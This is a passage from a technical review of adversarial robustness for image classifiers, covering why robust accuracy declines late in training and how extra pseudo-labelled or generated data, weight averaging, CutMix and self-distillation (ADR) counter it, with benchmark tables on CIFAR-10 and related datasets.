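$$n \le c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

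The upper bound comes from comparing the average score of the correct class, about d, with the most an attacker can lower it, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. With few examples, w is mostly noise of size σ/√n per entry, so the attacker can lower the score by about εdσ/√n. This amount is well below d only when n exceeds some multiple of ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

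Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 0.25 and every entry of θ is +1 or −1. After one training example, the classifier mislabels fewer than one in 10,000 unaltered inputs. But an attack can lower the score by about 10,200, slightly more than the average score of 10,000, so the classifier mislabels about half of the attacked inputs. After four training examples, an attack can lower the score by only about 5,400, and the classifier mislabels fewer than one in 1,000 attacked inputs.

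The proof of the lower bound uses a single attack that defeats every learning algorithm. With few examples, the learner's best estimate of each entry of θ is smaller than ε, so an attacker can subtract the whole estimate from one class and add it to the other. The learner then can't tell the two classes apart, because the shift removes all the information the examples gave about θ.

The theorem shows that robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning, but not how much more CIFAR-10 needs. In the case above, the gap was three training examples. The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every entry is +1 or −1, and a classifier can undo any attack with ε below 1 by first rounding each entry, so one training example is again enough. Rounding helped on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

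Real images show a gap like the one in the Gaussian model. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. Standard accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did.

None of this explains why robust accuracy falls late in training, since the amount of data is the same at epoch 100 as at epoch 200. The missing step is that a network short of data eventually starts fitting accidents of its training set. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, proved a version of that step for regression with noisy labels. If R is the model's average squared error on unaltered training inputs, s² the noise variance, L the steepest slope the model can have and r the attack radius, then

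$$\text{robust loss on new data} - \text{robust loss on training data} \;\ge\; s^2 - \big(\sqrt{R} + Lr\big)^2$$

With s² = 0.25 and Lr = 0.1, the guaranteed gap grows from 0 to 0.21 as training error falls from 0.16 to 0.01. The guarantee holds only for models with a limited slope, and it bounds the gap rather than the test loss.

### Pseudo-labelling step by step

Labelling hundreds of thousands of new images by hand is expensive, but Carmon and colleagues noticed that robustness depends little on the labels. It requires a network's prediction to stay the same near each natural image, whatever that prediction is. An ordinary classifier already labels CIFAR-10 images with 96% accuracy, so its predictions can replace human labels. Carmon and colleagues proved that, in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, the number of labels needed for ordinary learning is also enough for robust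 learning, given enough unlabelled examples. This works because the wrong predictions partly cancel out when averaged.

For CIFAR-10, they took their new images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from web searches. CIFAR-10 is itself a hand-labelled subset of it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary WRN-28-10 on the 50,000 labelled images.
2. Train a second network to sort images into eleven classes, the ten in CIFAR-10 and "none of these". A million random pictures from the collection serve as examples of the eleventh class.
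3. Remove near-copies of the CIFAR-10 test images from the collection, which leaves about 66 million pictures, and score the rest with the second network.
4. Keep the 50,000 highest-scoring pictures for each class, 500,000 in all, and give each one the label that the first network predicts.
5. Train the robust network with TRADES on batches of 128 original and 128 new images.

Carmon and colleagues estimated that 90–95% of the selected images were relevant, but many of those chosen as frogs or deer showed something else.

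The true labels of SVHN's extra images are known, so pseudo-labels can be compared with them directly. With 73,000 labelled images, a WRN-16-8 reached 75.3% robust accuracy against a tuned PGD attack of radius 4/255. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%. Some of the gain from the extra images may come from avoiding late overfitting, but using true labels instead of pseudo-labels added only 0.4 percentage points.

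Similarly, on CIFAR-10, a network trained with 8,000 of the original labels plus the unlabelled images matched the robust accuracy of the best earlier network trained with all 50,000 labels. But the network used to select the extra images was trained with all 50,000 labels, so this test somewhat understates how many labels the method needs.

In ordinary training, the same 500,000 images raised standard accuracy only from 96.0% to 96.4% and left the network with 0% robust accuracy. We would expect this gap, 0.4 points gained in ordinary training against 8.4 in robust training, from the sample-size argument.

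### Whether extra images stop the late decline

When Carmon and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy fell late in training under two sets of training settings. It did not fall when they added the extra images. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, plotted the same comparison for a WRN-28-10 under PGD-40. Robust accuracy fell shortly after the learning rate dropped when they used no extra data, but it did not fall when they added the 500,000 pseudo-labelled images.

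Rice and colleagues' semi-supervised run was more erratic late in training, but it also showed no steady decline. They used a smaller network and a different schedule, and no one has shown which difference matters.

One possible reason is that each image was repeated less often during training. In a normal 200-epoch run, the network trains on each image 200 times, with small random shifts and flips. Carmon and colleagues made 39,000 updates, so their network trained on each original image about 100 times and on each new one about ten times, which gave it much less chance to memorise the new images. This only weakly supports the data-shortage view, because almost any explanation of robust overfitting would predict less of it when images repeat less often.

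### Quality, quantity and the mixing ratio

A larger set of extra images is not necessarily better. Gowal and colleagues tested this in 2020 by building sets from 80 Million Tiny Images with a different classifier. They ranked the images within each class and kept the top 200,000, 500,000 or one million overall, so each larger set contained the smaller ones plus lower-ranked images. They trained WRN-28-10s on these sets with plain adversarial training and tested them, as before, with AutoAttack's two PGD attacks plus MultiTargeted.

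| Extra images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| 200,000 | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| 500,000 | 90.68% | 59.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 91.00% | 58.89% |
| 500,000 chosen by Carmon and colleagues | 90.93% | 58.41% |

The best 200,000 images gave more than three-quarters of the largest gain. Gowal and colleagues describe the step from 500,000 to a million images as harmful, but the difference is 0.23 points and repeated runs varied by about 0.25, so it is safer to say that the gain levelled off. The choice of classifier seems to matter more, since the new set of 500,000 beat the old one by 0.71 points.

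This test changes quality as well as quantity, because lower-ranked pictures are less likely to show a CIFAR-10 object. To vary quantity alone, Carmon and colleagues drew random subsets of their 500,000 images. Adding 100,000 images gave about half the gain of adding the full set. Adding 40,000 did worse than adding none, which they attributed to training settings that didn't suit so small a set. They warned against reading a firm trend into the results.

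To vary only the quality of the data, they kept the total at 500,000 images and replaced some of the chosen ones with random pictures from the collection. A smaller network, a WRN-40-2, gained almost nothing from an entirely random set. It gained noticeably when half the images were relevant, and with 80% relevant it did about as well as with the original set. Adversarial training therefore tolerates a fair amount of irrelevant data. Irrelevant data does more harm in the Gaussian model, where the learner needs four times as many unlabelled examples in total if only half of them are relevant.

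The proportion of each kind of image in a batch matters too. In the usual 1:1 mix of original and extra images, each original counts ten times as much as each extra image, because there are a tenth as many originals. Gowal and colleagues found that a 3:7 ratio, which reduces the weight of each original to about four times that of an extra image, added 0.95 points of robust accuracy. Giving the originals more weight gradually removed the benefit of the extra data. Softening the pseudo-labels to allow for mistakes didn't help at any setting they tried.

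Extra data also helped much stronger networks. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with TRADES, SiLU and weight averaging, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.20% without extra images and 65.88% with them. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 30.03% to 36.88%, and on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks of radius 128/255, it rose from 74.50% to 80.53%.

### Images from a generative model

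The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) looked for a replacement that needed no outside images. They took generative models trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, sampled a million new images from each, and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. They then trained WRN-28-10s on a mix of original and generated images, using TRADES and weight averaging.

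The table compares five generators. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far generated images are from real ones in the statistics of the features that a network trained to recognise objects extracts from them. A lower FID is better. The attacks are the same as in the previous table.

| Source of one million images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No generated images | – | 54.44% |
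| Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

DDPM is a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Adding its images to the training data raised robust accuracy by 6.3 points. Even the Gaussian images, which are little more than coloured blurs, helped slightly.

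FID is a useful but incomplete guide to robust accuracy, because StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM but lower robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues looked for the reason by finding each generated image's nearest neighbour among equal numbers of training, test and other generated images. For an ideal generator, the neighbours would come equally from the three groups. For BigGAN, 70% were other BigGAN images, so its samples were either too similar to each other or too different from real images, which fits its poor result. The shares for DDPM and StyleGAN2 were 42% and 45%, a difference that seems too small to explain their 2.6-point gap in robust accuracy.

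It may seem odd that these images help at all, when the generator has seen nothing that the classifier hasn't. The explanation is similar to the one for pseudo-labels. The ordinary classifier knows the right answer for most realistic images, but adversarial training can enforce a stable answer only around the images it is given. A generator supplies many more realistic places to enforce it. Gowal and colleagues proved that a network with unlimited capacity could become as robust as one trained on the true distribution if three conditions hold:

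- the ordinary classifier is right on every realistic image;
- the generator never produces an adversarial example for that classifier;
- the generator has some chance of producing images close to every realistic image.

No real system meets all of these, but falling modestly short of them did little damage. When the classifier that supplied the labels was only 74.47% accurate, the WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15%.

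Training on a narrow range of images did more harm. A network trained only on BigGAN images classified about 95% of attacked BigGAN images correctly, but only 43.34% of attacked CIFAR-10 test images. A network trained only on DDPM images classified 58.43% of the attacked test images correctly. This was under six points below its accuracy on attacked DDPM images, and four points above the accuracy of a network trained only on real images.

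Real images still improved robustness more per image than generated ones. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) notes that a million DDPM images fall short of 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images. For a WRN-70-16, Gowal and colleagues give a robust accuracy of 63.58% with the generated images and 65.87% with the real ones. They closed the gap by using 100 million DDPM images, reaching 66.10% after 2,000 epochs. The same recipe raised a ResNet-18 from 50.64% to 58.50%, above the 57.14% that the far larger WRN-70-16 reached without extra data.

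### Better generators and larger sets

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether training data from a better diffusion model improves robustness. It replaced DDPM with a newer model, EDM, which has a better FID (1.97 against 3.17), although the two models' images look equally good to a person. Training again used TRADES, SiLU and weight averaging, and evaluation used AutoAttack. The DDPM rows below come from *Fixing Data Augmentation*, which also used CutMix.

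| Network | Generated images | Batch size | Epochs | Standard | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, DDPM | 1,024 | 800 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, EDM | 1,024 | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million, EDM | 2,048 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WRN-28-10 | 50 million, EDM | 2,048 | 1,600 | 92.27% | 67.17% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million, DDPM | 1,024 | 800 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
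| WRN-70-16 | 1 million, EDM | 512 | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| WRN-70-16 | 5 million, EDM | 512 | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million, EDM | 1,024 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two rows have the same network, batch size and number of epochs. Replacing DDPM images with EDM images raised robust accuracy by 3.2 points and standard accuracy by 4.1 points. Image quality may not explain all of the gain, though. Wang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the 20% that an ordinary classifier scored highest. They also specified a class for each image EDM generated, so each image came with its label. The DDPM images came from a model that can't generate images for a specified class, so another network had to predict their labels.

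It is harder to tell when more images stop helping, because Wang and colleagues usually trained for longer when they used more. The WRN-28-10 did almost equally well with 20 million images over 2,400 epochs and 50 million over 1,600. The WRN-70-16 gained 2.8 points when the number of images rose from 5 million to 50 million, but it also trained for two and a half times as long.

Wang and colleagues define an epoch as 50,000 images whatever the size of the generated set, and with the larger sets 80% of those images are generated. In the run with 50 million generated images and 1,600 epochs, the network therefore trained on each generated image only 1.3 times on average. A bigger set could hardly reduce this repetition further, and extra images would help only if training also ran for longer. The network still trained on each original image 320 times, yet Wang and colleagues report that EDM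 data eliminates robust overfitting.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict robustness from the size of the network, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. They concluded that the leading methods had used more compute than their level of robustness required.

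### What the extra images cost

One could object that extra data isn't a regulariser, because adding half a million photographs changes the training set. On this view, comparing a network trained on 550,000 images with an early-stopped one trained on 50,000 shows only that more data helps, which was not in dispute.

For real photographs, the objection is largely right. The comparison is useful to someone who has the extra images, but it doesn't show that early stopping makes poor use of the images it is given. Extra computation is a smaller concern. In the 2020 experiments by Gowal and colleagues, each run with extra data processed about 20 million images in about two hours, and each run without it processed about 10 million in about an hour and a half. The shorter runs had already passed their peak, so training for twice as long would probably not have helped.

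Generated images are a better test, because a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 brings in no outside data. The fairest comparison in the table of generators is between 54.44% without generated images and 60.73% with them. Both networks had the same design and the same 50,000 original images, and Gowal and colleagues chose both checkpoints on validation images. The second network also required training the generator and the ordinary classifier, and sampling a million images. Used this way, generated data works much like a regulariser, and it beat early stopping by 6.3 points.

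The best results take much more compute. Generated data adds no training time per epoch, as Wang and colleagues point out, but they trained for up to 2,400 epochs, while the networks without generated data in their comparison were trained for 200 or fewer. EDM needs about 20 steps to produce an image, so 50 million images take about a billion steps. Anyone can reuse the images, and Gowal and colleagues released theirs.

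Generators can also bring in outside data unnoticed. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of EDM on TinyImageNet, using a million generated images from each. Without generated images, a WRN-28-10 scored 21.56% under AutoAttack. Images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised the score by 1.8 points, to 23.40%. Images from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet raised it by 9.7 points over the same baseline, to 31.30%. Most of this larger gain presumably comes from the additional real photographs used to train the generator.

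### Where extra data is unavailable or helps little

Real images are harder to obtain than synthetic ones. CIFAR-10 is unusual in having a huge collection of similar images to draw on, and even there Carmon and colleagues doubted they could find many more than 500,000 relevant ones. Many tasks have no such collection. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks, also records whether an entry used external data, so a method that depends on it falls into a different category.

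Training on generated images requires a generator that works well on the dataset at hand, and the small gain on TinyImageNet suggests that this isn't guaranteed. On CIFAR-100, DDPM images added only 2.5 points to the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10, less than half the gain on CIFAR-10. A better generator improved the CIFAR-100 results, however. With a million generated images, the same type of network reached 32.06% using DDPM and 35.65% using EDM. Using 50 million EDM images raised this to 38.83%.

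Generated data has helped least on ImageNet, which already has over a million training images. Gowal and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 for 200 epochs at a radius of 4/255, and adding five million DDPM images raised its robust accuracy from 44.44% to 45.30%. A smaller ResNet-50 gained only 0.18 points. Without generated images, training the ResNet-152 for 200 epochs instead of 100 added 4.4 points, so these networks were limited by training length rather than by data.

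## The case for averaging weights

Many of the most robust networks trained on extra images also used weight averaging. Training is unchanged, but researchers evaluate a running average of the weights from the run instead of the weights at a single checkpoint. Averaging needs no new images and almost no extra computation. Gowal and colleagues found that it raised the robust accuracy of an early-stopped WRN-28-10 from 50.80% to 52.21% under their strong attacks, a slightly larger gain than they got from TRADES. However, averaging does not stop robust overfitting. The most robust averaged networks trained without extra images also used image augmentations that had seemed useless on their own.

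### Equal and exponential averages

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) comes from ordinary training. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, start from a network that has completed all or most of a normal run. They continue training with a learning rate that either stays high or repeatedly falls and jumps back up. At the end of each epoch or cycle, they add the current weights w to an equal average of the n networks saved so far:

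$$w_{\text{SWA}} \leftarrow \frac{n\,w_{\text{SWA}} + w}{n+1}$$

Training continues from w, so the average never influences training. If the network uses batch normalisation, it needs one more pass over the training images at the end to collect the right statistics for the averaged weights. The only other overhead is a second copy of the weights, which adds around 10% to memory use.

Most work on adversarial training uses an exponential moving average instead, updated at every training step:

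$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Here θ is the current weights, θ′ is the average and τ is the decay rate, just below 1. Expanding the formula shows that the weights from k steps ago make up (1 − τ)τᵏ of the average. With τ = 0.999, the latest 1,000 steps make up 63% of the average and the latest 3,000 make up 95%, so the effective averaging window is roughly 1/(1 − τ) = 1,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 steps is about ten epochs at a batch size of 512, where an epoch takes about 98 steps, but only 2.6 epochs at a batch size of 128.

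An average that discounts old weights this quickly can't protect a network from robust overfitting for long. Suppose that robust accuracy peaks at epoch 105 and the batch size is 512. By epoch 150, weights from before the peak make up only about 1% of the average. An equal average started at epoch 100 would discount them more slowly, but they would still make up only 10% by epoch 150.

### A flatter minimum or a cheap ensemble

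Izmailov and colleagues give a geometric explanation for the benefit of averaging weights. At a high learning rate, the weights keep moving around near the edge of a valley in the loss landscape instead of settling at the bottom. Suppose the saved networks lie at distance r from the centre, in independent random directions. The average of n of them then lies at a typical distance of r/√n from the centre. If the loss rises with the square of the distance, averaging 25 networks removes 96% of the excess loss. Real checkpoints from one run are not independent, so the benefit is smaller.

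The centre is also safer when the training and test loss landscapes are slightly misaligned, which is the argument behind AWP too. In non-adversarial training, Izmailov and colleagues found that SWA often had a slightly higher training loss than conventional training but a lower test error, by more than 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on CIFAR-10. They also had to move the averaged weights further in random directions to increase the error by the same amount. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* lists weight averaging among the methods known to improve flatness in adversarial training.

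The other explanation is that an averaged network behaves like an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. Let θ₁, …, θₙ be the saved weights, θ̄ their average and f one of the network's class scores for a given image. Expanding f around θ̄ gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(\theta_i) \;\approx\; f(\bar\theta) + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (\theta_i-\bar\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla^2 f(\bar\theta)\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta)$$

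The first-order terms cancel because the deviations from the average sum to zero. If the saved weights are close together, or f is nearly linear in them, the averaged network gives almost the same scores as the ensemble. Each prediction also requires running only one network instead of n.

Rebuffi and colleagues favour this account and point out that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear. But much of the evidence is for linearity in the image, whereas the account depends on linearity in the weights. The linear approximation also fails when the weights are far apart. In Rebuffi and colleagues' training curves, the averaged network briefly lost accuracy just after the learning rate dropped, which they attribute to averaging very different weights.

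### What averaging adds by itself

Gowal and colleagues tested nine decay rates on a WRN-28-10 with plain adversarial training and early stopping. The table shows robust accuracy for some of these rates under the same strong attacks.

| Decay rate τ | Approximate memory | No extra images | 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | – | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 50.46% | 58.12% |
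| 0.9875 | 80 steps | 51.45% | 58.33% |
| 0.995 | 200 steps | 52.10% | 59.14% |
| 0.9975 | 400 steps | 52.31% | 58.19% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 52.21% | 57.16% |

Very short averages had no effect. Without extra images, Gowal and colleagues report a gain of 1.41 points with τ = 0.999, and τ = 0.9975 did marginally better. Both gains are several times the run-to-run variation of 0.23 points. The gain of 0.73 points with extra images is less certain, because it is the best of nine settings and repeated runs without averaging varied by 0.25 points.

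With extra images, the longest average, over 1,000 steps, was 1.25 points worse than no averaging. Robust overfitting is an unlikely cause, since the extra images had largely removed it. The average may instead have included outdated weights, because it covered more of the run. Training lasted only 19,500 steps with extra images, compared with 78,000 without, so 1,000 steps made up 5% of the run instead of 1.3%. As a share of the run, the best averaging lengths were similar, at about 1% with extra images and 0.5% without.

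*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) likewise found that, in ordinary training, an averaging window of around 1% of the run gave the fastest progress across a range of tasks. Its windows are not measured in quite the same way as these exponential averages, but the agreement suggests setting τ by the length of the run instead of copying it from another paper.

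Averaging also made early stopping easier. The averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, while the peak of an unaveraged network comes shortly after the second learning rate drop and is easy to miss. Someone who tests checkpoints only occasionally would therefore lose less with the averaged network.

### Combining averaging with soft targets

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combined SWA with soft targets in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, at about the same time as Gowal and colleagues' work. Ordinary labels train a network to give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. A soft target spreads some of the probability over the other classes, so a cat that looks a little like a dog might be labelled 80% cat and 15% dog. In knowledge distillation, these probabilities come from another trained network, called the teacher.

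Chen and colleagues used two teachers of the same design as the new network, one trained adversarially and the other trained ordinarily. AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* describes the training loss as a weighted sum of the usual adversarial loss, a penalty for differing from the robust teacher, and a penalty for differing from the ordinary one. The file names in the code's instructions, copied on Ecosyste.ms, show that each teacher is the best checkpoint from its own run. So the method itself relies on early stopping, and it requires two complete training runs before the main one.

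Chen and colleagues found that the combination raised standard accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points across five datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10), ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attackers, and three training methods (PGD, TRADES and FGSM). The robust gains are presumably measured against early-stopped networks, because preventing the late decline would by itself gain several points over a last checkpoint. The smallest robust gains are too small to matter much. The gains in standard accuracy are more impressive, and they address the main drawback of early stopping.

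Chen and colleagues' standard test was PGD-20, which can overstate robustness. To check for gradient masking, they also used transfer attacks, which test a network on images altered to fool a different one. These attacks don't need the tested network's gradients, so masking can't block them. But the altered images are less effective on a network they weren't made for, so a transfer attack could miss a masking effect of a point or two. AutoAttack would be a stricter test.

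It is unclear whether all three parts are necessary. Dong and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found distillation from the robust teacher prevented robust overfitting only when combined with both SWA and the ordinary teacher. Dong and colleagues prevented it with the robust teacher alone, after tuning the distillation settings. They also warned that SWA's effect may depend heavily on when averaging starts and how quickly the average discounts old weights. Chen and colleagues started averaging at the first learning rate drop, just as overfitting begins.

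The teacher's knowledge seems to matter, because softening every label in the same way is much less useful. Gowal and colleagues tried five strengths of label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the probability from the correct class to all the classes equally. Robust accuracy ranged from 50.26% to 51.25% with no trend across strengths, compared with 50.80% without smoothing.

### Why averaging needs checkpoints that stay robust

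Rebuffi and colleagues plotted the robust accuracy of an averaged WRN-28-10 throughout training. The averaged network was more robust than the unaveraged one, but its robust accuracy still declined after the learning rate dropped. Adding 500,000 extra images stopped this late decline, and averaging improved the network further. They concluded that averaging helps more when the averaged checkpoints remain about equally robust. An ensemble likewise benefits from members that are equally good but make different mistakes, and suffers when some members are much worse than the others.

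They could test this without extra images because some augmentations slow robust overfitting. The usual augmentation, padding and cropping, shifts each image by a few pixels. Cutout blanks out a square of each image, and CutMix fills that square with part of another image and mixes the two labels to match. Rice and colleagues had already found that cutout and mixup reduce the late decline in robust accuracy without raising its peak.

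The networks in this test used TRADES and SiLU and trained for 400 epochs, with a decay rate of 0.999. Without averaging, their robust accuracy under PGD-40 behaved as follows:

- With padding and cropping, it fell as soon as the learning rate dropped.
- With cutout, it peaked at about the same level and also fell.
- With mixup, it peaked clearly lower but did not fall.
- With CutMix, it peaked at about the same level as with padding and cropping and did not fall.

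Averaging changed the ranking. Mixup's averaged network kept improving to the end of the run and overtook the one trained with padding and cropping, although its individual checkpoints were less robust. CutMix did best of all. The next table gives robust accuracy under the stronger attacks, with every network stopped early on held-out images:

| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain |
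|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% | 7.5 |
| Padding and cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.8 |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% | about 5 |

CutMix alone made the early-stopped network about a point less robust, a figure worked out from another experiment in Rebuffi and colleagues' paper. Weight averaging alone made the network 0.8 points more robust, and the two together made it 3.8 points more robust. The 3.06-point gain that the paper emphasises is the difference between the averaged networks with and without CutMix.

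That comparison may slightly favour CutMix, because the main experiments used a decay rate of 0.999, which suited CutMix better than the padding-and-cropping baseline. When Rebuffi and colleagues varied the decay rate, padding and cropping worked best at 0.9925, which averages weights over roughly the last 130 steps, or 1.4 epochs. Longer averages included too many overfitted weights. With CutMix, robust accuracy kept rising with the decay rate.

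The first row of the table does not fit the hypothesis well. A network trained without augmentation should overfit badly, yet it gained more from averaging than either of the others. This may be because averaging works well early in training, before the decline starts, and so produces a good peak for early stopping to select. If so, averaging has two separate benefits, and the hypothesis describes only the one late in training.

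Rebuffi and colleagues also looked for differences between checkpoints that an ensemble could exploit. They took three snapshots with nearly the same robust accuracy from a single CutMix run. Of the 10,000 attacked test images, each snapshot misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right. A majority vote would correct all of these mistakes but would lose the images that only one snapshot got right.

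Real ensembles showed a similar pattern. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks gave 56.35%, 3.82 points better than one network. Two networks trained with padding and cropping reached 55.69%, 1.25 points better than one. These gains are not quite comparable, because the single network in the second case already used weight averaging. Compared with a single network without weight averaging, the gain was 2.0 points, still well below the gain for CutMix.

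### Which augmentations benefit

When Rebuffi and colleagues averaged weights, augmentations that replace or remove a patch did much better than those that blend whole images. CutMix and cutout worked best with a patch 20 pixels wide, which covers nearly 40% of the image. Mixup worked best when its blends stayed close to one of the two originals, but even then it beat padding and cropping by only about one point.

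They suggest that robust networks depend on fine local detail, which blending destroys but patching preserves except at the patch's edges. Tests of individual image changes offer some support. Compared with the median change, inverting the colours lowered robust accuracy on validation images by five to seven points, and reducing the number of colour levels lowered it by up to four. They removed these and one other harmful change from RandAugment, a method that applies randomly chosen changes, then combined it with CutMix and reached 58.09%.

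The augmentation also has to come before the attack, because pasting a patch over an already attacked image destroys part of the attack, and the network then trains on weaker examples.

In 2020, Rice and colleagues found that augmentation added almost nothing to early stopping, and Gowal and colleagues found that three more elaborate schemes, AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix, all lowered robust accuracy. RandAugment lowered it from 50.80% to 47.37%. Neither group combined augmentation with weight averaging. A year later, RandAugment with averaging and tuned settings reached 55.46%, a percentage point above padding and cropping. This revises the 2020 findings, which still hold for the peak robust accuracy of a network trained without averaging.

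### CutMix on other networks and datasets

CutMix with averaging also worked on other networks. Both columns of robust accuracy in this table are for averaged networks on CIFAR-10, under the same strong attacks:

| Network | Robust, padding and cropping | Robust, CutMix | Standard, padding and cropping | Standard, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.52% | 52.28% | 83.12% | 80.57% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.52% | 54.80% | 84.68% | 83.35% |
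| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | 84.32% | 86.09% |
| WRN-34-20 | 55.69% | 59.25% | 85.80% | 87.80% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | 86.02% | 87.25% |

The wide networks gained about three points or more of robust accuracy, and their standard accuracy rose too. The ResNet-18 gained 1.76 points of robust accuracy but lost 2.55 points of standard accuracy, so it may only have traded one for the other. CutMix makes the training images harder to fit, and a small network has less capacity to fit them.

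The WRN-70-16 set a new record for CIFAR-10 without external data. Its score under the full AutoAttack was also 60.07%. The gradient-free Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the other attacks had missed, and increasing the number of PGD steps from 50 to as many as 1,000 made almost no difference. Gradient masking is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

With a WRN-28-10, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points against ℓ2 attacks of radius 128/255 and by 2.0 points on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 from 30.62% to 33.24% and its standard accuracy from 59.65% to 65.76%. On SVHN the gain was only 0.5 points, probably because many of the photographs show several digits and the pasted patch can cover the labelled one.

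CutMix is much less useful when a network already trains on many extra images. With 500,000 pseudo-labelled images added, CutMix lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 63.05% to 62.06% but raised that of a WRN-70-16 from 65.88% to 66.56%. The extra images had already stopped robust accuracy from falling late in training, so CutMix had little left to prevent. The smaller network may also have lacked the capacity to use both.

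### Using the averaged network as a teacher

Weight averaging is easy to combine with soft targets because the averaged network can serve as the teacher, without training a separate one in advance. An averaged network used this way is called a self-ensemble or mean teacher.

In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) developed a version called ADR. They noticed that robust networks are less confident on images they misclassify, and that these networks' predictions change little under attack. Ordinary labels push a network towards complete confidence on every training image. They may also describe an altered image badly, which is one proposed explanation for robust overfitting.

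For each training image, ADR builds a new target in three steps:

1. Run the averaged network on the unaltered image and divide its class scores by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities p. A higher temperature gives more even probabilities.
2. Choose how far to trust the result. The starting value is λ, but if the averaged network prefers a wrong class, ADR reduces λ by the difference g between that class's probability and the correct one's, and never lets it fall below zero.
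3. Mix the probabilities with the ordinary label y to get the target q = λᵢp + (1 − λᵢ)y, where λᵢ is the value chosen for this image.

The network then uses q in place of the label, both to create the attacked image and to learn from it. On CIFAR-10, T falls from 2.5 to 2 during training and λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95, because the averaged network becomes a better teacher.

Suppose λ = 0.9 and the averaged network gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.3 for cat and 0.5 for dog. Then g = 0.2 and λᵢ = 0.7, so the target is 0.51 for cat and 0.35 for dog. The correct class always stays ahead. As long as λᵢ is above zero, its lead over the wrongly preferred class is

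$$1-(\lambda-g)(1+g) = (1-\lambda)(1+g)+g^2$$

which is positive whenever g is. If λᵢ is zero, the target is just the ordinary label.

Wu, Wang and Chen tested ADR on a ResNet-18 with AutoAttack, choosing the best checkpoint on validation images:

| Dataset and method | Robust, best | Robust, last | Standard, best | Standard, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 48.81% | 43.19% | 82.52% | 83.77% |
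| CIFAR-10, plain + ADR | 50.38% | 47.18% | 82.41% | 85.08% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.10% | 48.17% | 82.95% | 82.42% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES + ADR | 51.02% | 50.40% | 83.40% | 83.76% |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 24.95% | 19.66% | 55.81% | 56.58% |
| CIFAR-100, plain + ADR | 26.87% | 24.23% | 56.10% | 56.95% |
| TinyImageNet, plain | 18.06% | 15.86% | 45.87% | 49.35% |
| TinyImageNet, plain + ADR | 19.46% | 18.83% | 48.19% | 47.65% |

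ADR raised peak robustness in every case, so using it with early stopping works better than early stopping alone. It doesn't fully replace early stopping, because with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the last ADR checkpoint was still less robust than the early-stopped network without ADR.

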